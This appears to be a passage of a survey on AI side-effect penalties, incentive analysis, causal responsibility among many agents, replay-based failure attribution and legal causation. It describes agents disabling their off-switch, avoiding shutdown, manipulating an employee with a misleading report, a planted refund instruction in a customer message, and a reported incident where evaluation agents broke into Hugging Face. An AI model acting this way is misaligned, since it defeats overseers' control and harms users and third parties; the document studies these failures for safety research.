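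Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its real task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward of type i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and afterwards did whatever was best for reward i. With ∅ as the action of doing nothing, attainable utility preservation uses

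Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

and trains the agent on the reward

R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. These goals don't have to include the one the designers really care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner and be unable to get it out. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some of them tends to preserve its ability to pursue the others.

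The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when an agent is about to be shut down, because an agent that disables its off-switch can do more than one that has been switched off. A penalty on losses alone therefore doesn't discourage disabling the switch, and in the experiments, agents with that penalty disabled it. Agents using the full method, with absolute changes, stepwise inaction and rollouts, left the switch alone and also passed the other four tests. When Turner and colleagues changed only the baseline, using the starting state again led to interference, and using inaction from the start again led to offsetting.

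### When an agent should undo its own work

Rollouts don't solve every problem with delayed effects. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gave the example of an agent that has to drive along a straight road where a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving unless the agent intervenes, so doing nothing at that point means hitting the pedestrian.

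Let D be the penalty for the pedestrian's death. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts:

1. Accelerating costs D, because the pedestrian dies in the rollout from the moving car but not in the rollout from the parked one.
2. Driving through the red light costs nothing, because that is what happens if the agent does nothing at this step.
3. Stopping doesn't cancel the D that the agent has already paid, and it may incur a further penalty for departing from what would otherwise happen.

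The agent therefore has no incentive to stop. The baseline for its later actions already includes its earlier one. The inaction baseline is a world where the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive, so measuring against it does reward stopping.

Stopping at the light is a form of offsetting, since it undoes the acceleration. We want an agent to undo some of its effects, such as the front door it left open on its way to the shop, but not others, such as the rescue of the vase. The rescue was the purpose of the agent's task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for leaving either effect in place, while the inaction baseline encourages it to undo both.

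Krakovna proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. If the agent receives a reward for every step on which the vase is intact, it loses reward by putting the vase back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three reasons why this isn't enough. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent accept bad side effects of the finished task. Some tasks have no finished state. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is unsolved. Krakovna's solution works for the vase because the purpose of that task is easy to state, but people often want a task done for consequences that nobody wrote into the reward.

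### Responsibility for other people's effects

These examples contain only one agent whose choices matter. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner described a dilemma that arises when there are others. An agent penalized for everyone's effects has an incentive to stop other people from having any. If it is penalized only for its own, it has an incentive to get other people to cause effects on its behalf.

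Suppose an agent writes a report on disk usage, and an employee who reads it decides to delete a file. She would have left the file alone if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline the deletion is an effect of the agent and is penalized. The agent could avoid the penalty by locking her out of the server. We could instead hold her decision fixed, so that she deletes the file in the baseline too. The agent then gets no penalty for the deletion, even if it wrote a misleading report to bring it about. Neither baseline distinguishes an honest report from a manipulative one, which would require a standard for acceptable influence on people.

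Turner concluded that it was a mistake to think in terms of effects on the world at all. His alternative, attainable utility, considers only what the agent is able to achieve, so it doesn't require a list of the objects or variables the agent changed, or a decision about who changed them.

This removes some causal notions but not all. Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, ∅) are the expected results of taking an action and of doing nothing, so they are interventional quantities. The agent can learn them by trial and error, without a counterfactual about a particular past case, which is a practical advantage over the inaction baseline. But the penalty is still a difference between the expected results of two interventions. Krakovna described a baseline as a way to filter out effects that the agent did not cause, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) has the same role here.

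Attainable utility also misses some influence that matters to other people. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner acknowledged that if an agent breaks vases on the other side of the planet, the penalty will never count it, because the vases don't affect what the agent itself can achieve.

### The file and the spilled coffee

In the file example, the file is gone from the server at 12:05 whether or not the agent acts, so the deletion has no impact at that time under the inaction baseline. This baseline applies the but-for test to the whole state of the server, so it gives the same answer as that test in a case of preemption. Under the starting-state baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the missing file even if it leaves the file alone, and it can avoid the penalty only by cancelling a job that somebody else scheduled.

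The stepwise baseline with rollouts counts only the one minute during which the agent's deletion made a difference. Krakovna and colleagues' formula gives a difference k steps into the rollouts a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor. If each step lasts a minute and γ is 0.99, deleting the file counts for 0.01 when a job would have deleted it a minute later, and for 1 when there is no such job.

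With attainable utility, the penalty depends on what the agent could have done next. Suppose that an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every half-minute that ends with the file still on the server, and that γ is 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments. If the agent deletes the file, it can get nothing. If it waits and can then cancel the job, it can get 1/(1 − γ) = 250. If it waits but cannot cancel the job, it can get 1. The penalty for the deletion, before scaling, is 250 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the job would have removed the file in both. If we use rollouts in which the agent does nothing until after 12:01, the penalty is 0 in both cases. Such rollouts catch delayed effects, but they also remove the penalty for destroying something that was about to disappear.

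That excuse is acceptable if the engineer is asking how different the agent left the server, because an impact of zero at 12:05 is then correct. Accepting it as a rule for training is riskier, because the owner might have noticed the schedule 30 seconds after noon and cancelled the job herself.

Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in an example where an agent drives a car along a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is often an unsafe baseline for tasks that need continuous control.

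### Butterfly effects

Many real environments are chaotic, so a small disturbance now can make a large difference later. If an agent crosses a room instead of standing still, next month's weather may be different all over the world. Even this ordinary action has an enormous impact measured against either inaction baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that a large penalty on impact makes the agent do nothing, while one small enough to let it move may also let it cause serious side effects, because the penalty doesn't distinguish them from chaotic changes.

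An agent that can't predict the weather avoids this problem, because its expected outcomes are about the same whether it moves or not. So the objection gets stronger as agents get better at prediction. Describing the world only in coarse terms, such as average temperatures, may not solve the problem, because chaotic changes can show up there too and a more capable agent may benefit from a more detailed description. Relative reachability and attainable utility help to some extent, since rain on a different day leaves most goals as achievable as before. But they don't determine which changes are bad, and Lindner and colleagues think that a measure of deviation will eventually need some notion of value.

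### Work since 2025

According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require observable states, and advanced agents work in settings that nobody can fully observe. The older baselines are still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, describes an agent that compares each action with stepwise inaction and is penalized only for negative effects.

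*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of agents built on language models by testing finished systems. One such test, ToolEmu, replaces the agent's tools with a language model that imitates them, so risky actions have no real consequences.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry attainable utility over to such agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, score every action that the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. After each step, the weight of the penalty changes according to

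λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the loss observed at that step, α is the average loss that the user will tolerate, and η controls the speed of adjustment. Failures therefore make the agent more cautious. On a modified set of software tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned, and the rate of violations stayed close to the target.

This method no longer needs a complete model of the environment, since the overseers can use any scores they like. But its guarantee requires that a sufficiently cautious agent is safe, and the most cautious agent always takes the baseline action. Doing nothing would not be a safe baseline for a car on a highway. The guarantee also covers only losses that somebody observes and counts.

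### What an agent has reason to influence

All these penalties apply to what an agent changes, whether or not it gains from the change. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses which changes an agent could use to increase its reward. It uses a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that marks the agent's decision D and its utility U. In the paper's example, an algorithm chooses posts to show a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

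There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy π\*

E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations],

where both averages assume that the agent follows π\*. The term U_{X_d} is a nested counterfactual. We give X the value it would have had under some decision d, but leave the agent's actual decision in place for everything that doesn't run through X. The inequality means that the agent's influence on X makes a difference to its utility.

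Suppose that angry posts make the user angry and calm posts keep him calm. He clicks on an angry post with probability 0.9 if he is angry and 0.4 if he is calm. If the algorithm shows him a calm post, he clicks on it with probability 0.6. The best policy is therefore to show the angry post, which has an expected utility of 0.9. To test whether the algorithm has an incentive to influence his mood, we keep the angry post but give him the mood he would have had after a calm one. The expected utility falls to 0.4, so the incentive exists.

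Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. An engineer can therefore rule out some incentives before training the system. For example, she could reward the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* preferences. The diagram would then contain no path from changes in the user's opinions to the reward.

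The algorithm may still change the user's opinions. If the model predicts that he would click on angry posts, the algorithm shows them and he becomes angry, although it gains nothing from his anger. Everitt and colleagues state that their definition leaves out such side effects. The algorithm would also get more clicks if it could choose the user's original opinions, but it can't. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) excludes variables that an agent can't influence, because an incentive to control something should help us predict what the agent will do.

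An incentive is also different from an intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects intention with an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on what optimal policies would gain or lose. A badly trained agent might try to change the user's opinions even though this brings it no reward.

The path criterion takes the causal graph as given, and it shows only that an incentive is possible. In the file example, suppose the agent's reward depends on how much disk space is free at five past twelve. A path then runs from the agent's command through the loss of the file to the reward. But if the job runs every day, the file is lost whatever the agent does, so the two sides of the inequality are equal and there is no incentive. If the reward instead depends on how many files the agent itself removes, the agent has an incentive to remove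 the file but none to bring about its loss, because the loss has no path to the reward. On a day when the job doesn't run, the agent's command still brings about the loss.

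## Tracing an outcome to one agent among many

When many agents contribute to an outcome, there may be no but-for cause among them. If a hundred agents delete a file at the same instant, we could prevent any ninety-nine of the deletions and still lose the file. Halpern's modified definition counts each deletion only as part of a cause. This is usually not enough information for an engineer to decide which agent to fix, or for a court to decide who should pay.

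### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far each contributor was from making the difference. They use an early version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which lets us give other variables values that they did not actually have, within certain limits. Let k be the smallest number of such changes after which the outcome depends on X = x. The degree of responsibility of X = x for the outcome is then

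1/(k + 1),

or 0 if X = x is not a cause at all.

Suppose eleven people vote and Mr B wins 11–0. One voter's choice makes no difference unless five of the others switch sides, which leaves a vote of 6–5. The number of switches needed, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If Mr B instead wins 6–5, each of his six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five people who voted against him have a degree of 0.

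These degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a total. They are more useful as a measure of redundancy. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check how well a system tolerates faults, because a component with a degree of 1 can change the outcome by failing on its own.

In the file example, the agent's degree is 1 if we may suppose that the job found the file and left it alone. If we reject that supposition as unreasonable, the loss depends on the agent only if we cancel the job, so the agent's degree falls to 1/2. The job's degree is 0 in both cases.

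The definition has a weakness: it counts changes but ignores their size. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern discusses voters who control blocs of votes. Suppose one supporter of the winner controls 1,000 votes and another controls a single vote. If nobody can split a bloc, the single vote can never matter, so its owner has a degree of 0. If the first voter can split her bloc, moving 500 of her votes to the other side counts as one change and makes the single vote decisive. The second voter's degree is then 1/2, although everybody voted as before.

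Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected given what she believed before acting. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A court might instead use what a person should have believed. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of both measures, so the measures don't settle moral responsibility.

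### Shares that add up

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives shares that add up to the whole. Each contributor's share is the average change in the outcome when it joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

For the votes, we count anyone who hasn't yet joined as voting for Mr B's opponent. In the 11–0 election, the sixth person to join decides the result, and each voter is sixth in one eleventh of the possible orders. In the 6–5 election, the last of the six supporters to join decides the result.

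| | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter, 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each supporter, 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each of two deletions, either one sufficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each of two mistakes, both needed for a failure | 1 | 1/2 |

Assigning shares loses information, as the last two rows show. Two interchangeable contributors get half each whether the outcome needed both of them or only one. Shapley shares also don't reflect preemption unless the model includes which process produced the outcome. If we calculate them only from whether the file is lost, the agent and the scheduled job each get 1/2, even though the job removed nothing.

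In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that the 700 agents were interchangeable and that any 100 would have been enough. We would have to remove 600 before the attack depended on each of the rest, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/601. If the attack needed all 700, each agent's degree is 1. The Shapley share is 1/700 in both cases. The degree of responsibility is more informative for preventing another attack, because a value of 1/601 means that stopping a few agents would not have prevented this one.

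Both calculations treat the agents as separate contributors, like voters. But if the agents ran the same model, a change to that model could have changed how all of them behaved, as with the two identical machines that delete the same file. OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation was also a but-for cause of this attack, even if no single agent's participation was.

### Rerunning an agent from one step

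To calculate either measure, we need to know what would have happened under many combinations of contributions. With agents built on language models, we can sometimes find out by changing one step or input, running the agent again and comparing the outcomes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. At each step, the agent's model draws an action at random, with probabilities that depend on everything it has been given so far, and a tool returns a result. To test a step, Shah keeps all the earlier steps, has the model draw a new action at that step, and lets the run continue. Shah repeats this many times to estimate the probability of a bad outcome when that action is redrawn. The same method can force a particular action, alter a tool's result, edit the earlier messages or substitute another model.

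In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so rerunning the agent from that step should change little.

But rerunning from the order lookup also makes the model decide about the refund again, so the lookup seems to matter even if it had no influence on the decision. Shah therefore selects the *latest* step at which choosing again has a statistically detectable effect, called the point of commitment. This works when the later steps are nearly automatic. With enough repetitions, however, even a tiny effect becomes detectable, so the rule can shift the blame to a late, unimportant step.

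Testing steps one at a time also fails when a failure requires two mistakes together. If we test each mistake while keeping the other, each seems fully responsible. Shah uses Shapley shares to divide responsibility between the steps. In an invented run with a known answer, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two mistakes and about 0 to a third step, and the true total was 0.91.

*CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for corrections instead. A step counts as responsible if at least one proposed correction turns the failure into a success when the rest of the run is repeated. This can give a different result from Shah's method. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, having it choose again changes nothing, but a correction may make the run succeed. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a method called C3 tests one member of a team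 by keeping the history before its message and sampling other messages it might have sent.

All these methods need an environment that we can safely rerun. Shah uses simulated tools because rerunning a real refund would send the money again.

### Why the two runs need the same randomness

If later steps draw new random numbers in the rerun, the outcome may differ for reasons unrelated to the step we changed. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a draft from September, compares three measures of a step's effect:

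- **Marginal total effect:** choose again at the step, then let all later steps draw new random numbers.
- **Total effect with common random numbers:** choose again at the step, but give later steps the random numbers they had in the actual run.
- **Direct effect:** choose again at the step, but hold every later action at what it actually was.

The second measure follows abduction, action and prediction, because the random numbers are background conditions of the actual case.

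Mahale tests the measures on an invented chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The first and third steps are idle, meaning that they affect nothing. The second is a retrieval, which is a fair coin flip. The fourth is a tool call, which copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. Suppose that both came out as 1, so the outcome was 1. The effects are the average changes from that outcome:

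| Step | Marginal total effect | With common random numbers | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Under the first measure, the first idle step looks as important as the retrieval, because rerunning the chain from that step also repeats the retrieval. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no cut-off based on their size could separate them. Common random numbers solve this by leaving the retrieval unchanged.

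They create another problem, though. On one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. With the same random number, it would do the opposite whatever the retrieval was, so the outcome on these runs is always 0.5 and the retrieval's total effect is zero, even though its direct effect has a size of 0.25. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a step did nothing. A step whose choice is completely predictable also gets a zero, because choosing again never produces a different action to compare.

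The file example has the same problem. Both total effects of the agent's deletion are zero because of the job. The direct effect is nonzero because it is calculated with the job fixed at removing nothing, as in Halpern's definition. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the fixed actions would have been after the change, and here that probability is zero.

Mahale also compared common random numbers with Shah's rule on 60 simulated runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call in every run, but with common random numbers, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52. Mahale reasonably treats the two methods as addressing different questions, with Shah's rule identifying where the outcome became settled and common random numbers identifying which step's own action made the difference.

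Sharing randomness is harder with a real language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one, for example by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into an interval for each token and drawing a number. If we change an earlier step, the probabilities change and the intervals move. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the actual run and have 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the rerun. The same number then picks the same token only 60% of the time, because widening the first interval shifts the others.

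Maximal coupling instead keeps the original token as often as the new probabilities allow. For probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, this is

Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ),

or 80% in this example. In Mahale's simulations with a limit of 82%, reusing the draw gave between 63% and 0.4% agreement, and it did worst with large vocabularies.

Mahale recommends maximal coupling, which keeps the rerun as close as possible to the actual run. But if the deployed software uses intervals, its code determines which token the same draw would have picked, and maximal coupling may pick another. Both methods give each token the correct probability in each run taken separately, so experiments on the outputs alone can't show which is right, and only a record of how the software draws its tokens can. This is the gap between interventions and counterfactuals that Bareinboim and colleagues described.

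### What the log has to contain

Mahale derives twelve requirements for the records of an AI agent, grouped into three levels:

| What the company records | What this allows |
|---|---|
| The order and type of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and a fixed rule for scoring the outcome that doesn't use a language model | Reconstructing the run |
| The source of each random draw and the probabilities behind it, the exact model, software and hardware, which tools have lasting effects, and the outside data that tools read | Rerunning one step with the rest of the randomness unchanged |
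| The log for as long as the technical documentation, links between logs that different companies hold, and the sign of each effect, with how often any ratio of effects was undefined | Contesting the result |

Engineers can record the source of each random draw with almost no overhead if they plan for it, but they can't add the record afterwards. These records are needed even when a model is set to always choose its most probable token. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times with that setting, produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because the calculations varied with how many requests the server was handling.

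Mahale checked the formulas on invented chains and simulated token choices, but not on a language model. Mahale has also published a plan to test whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the steps with the largest causal effects, but has not run the experiment.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

Developers often have only a log to show what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labelling the agent and step at fault. They looked for the earliest decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. When language models tried to find the same answers from the logs, the best method for each task identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On the shorter logs, models shown the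 whole log at once identified the right step less often than random guessing would.

Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used the same benchmark and found these best results:

| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter logs, about 9 steps | 66.7% (Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
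| Longer logs, about 29 steps | 82.1% (Opus 5) | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

The percentages appear to come from test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so we can't compare them directly with the 2025 results. A single long log accounts for almost four percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. With one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The activations therefore contain information that the model's answers don't reflect. But the classifiers learned from failures that experts had labelled, so they may partly have picked up the experts' labelling habits.

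More complete logs also help. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 220 failures using logs of each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Their standard method found the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the right step in 17%. Rerunning the system to test suspected steps, the method closest to a causal test, raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

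The right answer differs between these benchmarks. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Zhang, Yin and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting the earliest error would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the task was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. So the scores partly measure agreement with a convention about the agents' duties.

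Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, replaced human labelling with replay. They corrected steps in failed runs until one correction produced a success, and they inserted faults into successful runs until one produced a failure. This gave them more than 2,000 labelled failures to train a model on. However, the method leaves out overdetermined failures, which no single correction would have prevented.

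*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also introduces faults deliberately. Its 275 runs cover ten types of fault and include fault-free runs for comparison. The strongest model tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault only 24.8% of the time.

### Whom people call the cause

Courts and the public don't usually calculate degrees of responsibility. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about invented cases in which somebody's bank account is hacked. Participants rated how far each party caused the loss, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

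| Case | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| Human tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells the human to make money by hacking | 84 | 56 |
| AI tells the human to make money, and he chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

In the first case, participants thought the loss was about as likely without the human's contribution as without the AI's, yet they rated the human as much more of a cause. Their causal judgements therefore depended on more than what they thought would have happened otherwise. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted autonomously and intended the harm. That explains why the human's rating fell when the AI chose the method. It also fits the fourth case, where the human carried out the AI's instruction but could have refused.

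Another study added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored the results of its safety tests or not done any. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause in both versions. Adding it lowered the human user's ratings but hardly affected the AI's.

The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the human had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 and the language model 69, while the human's rating fell from 51 to 25, even though the human had done the same thing in both versions. If jurors reason similarly, a lawyer could make a user seem less responsible by describing the software in more detail.

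### Proving causation in court

Carro and Lagnado note that legal liability requires the defendant to be a but-for cause of the injury. In the Hugging Face attack, the company meets this requirement more easily than any of its agents does. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 companies, the requirement would be much harder to meet, since each company could truthfully say that the attack would have succeeded without its agent.

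Legal systems make exceptions for such cases. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats each of several acts as a factual cause of a harm if each act alone would have been a but-for cause of that harm at the same time. The NESS test gives the same result.

Even when everyone agrees on the test, a claimant may be unable to prove what happened inside an AI system. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which counts software as a product, deals with this difficulty. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

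- Despite any evidence the defendant has disclosed, proof is excessively difficult for her, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
- She shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so they do not cover the July attack.

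The presumption helps with missing evidence but doesn't define causation. In the file example, no evidence is missing, but if a court applied the but-for test without exceptions, the company could rebut the presumption by pointing to the scheduled job. (The directive also covers lost data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes, which would exclude many files on a company's server.)

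The evidence needed to trace an outcome to one agent may not exist. As Mahale points out, people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions in the EU have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but the duty to design those systems to keep logs doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. For most of these systems, the law sets no minimum content for the logs. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, so a description of how an agent works may still exist long after the record of what it did to a particular person is gone.
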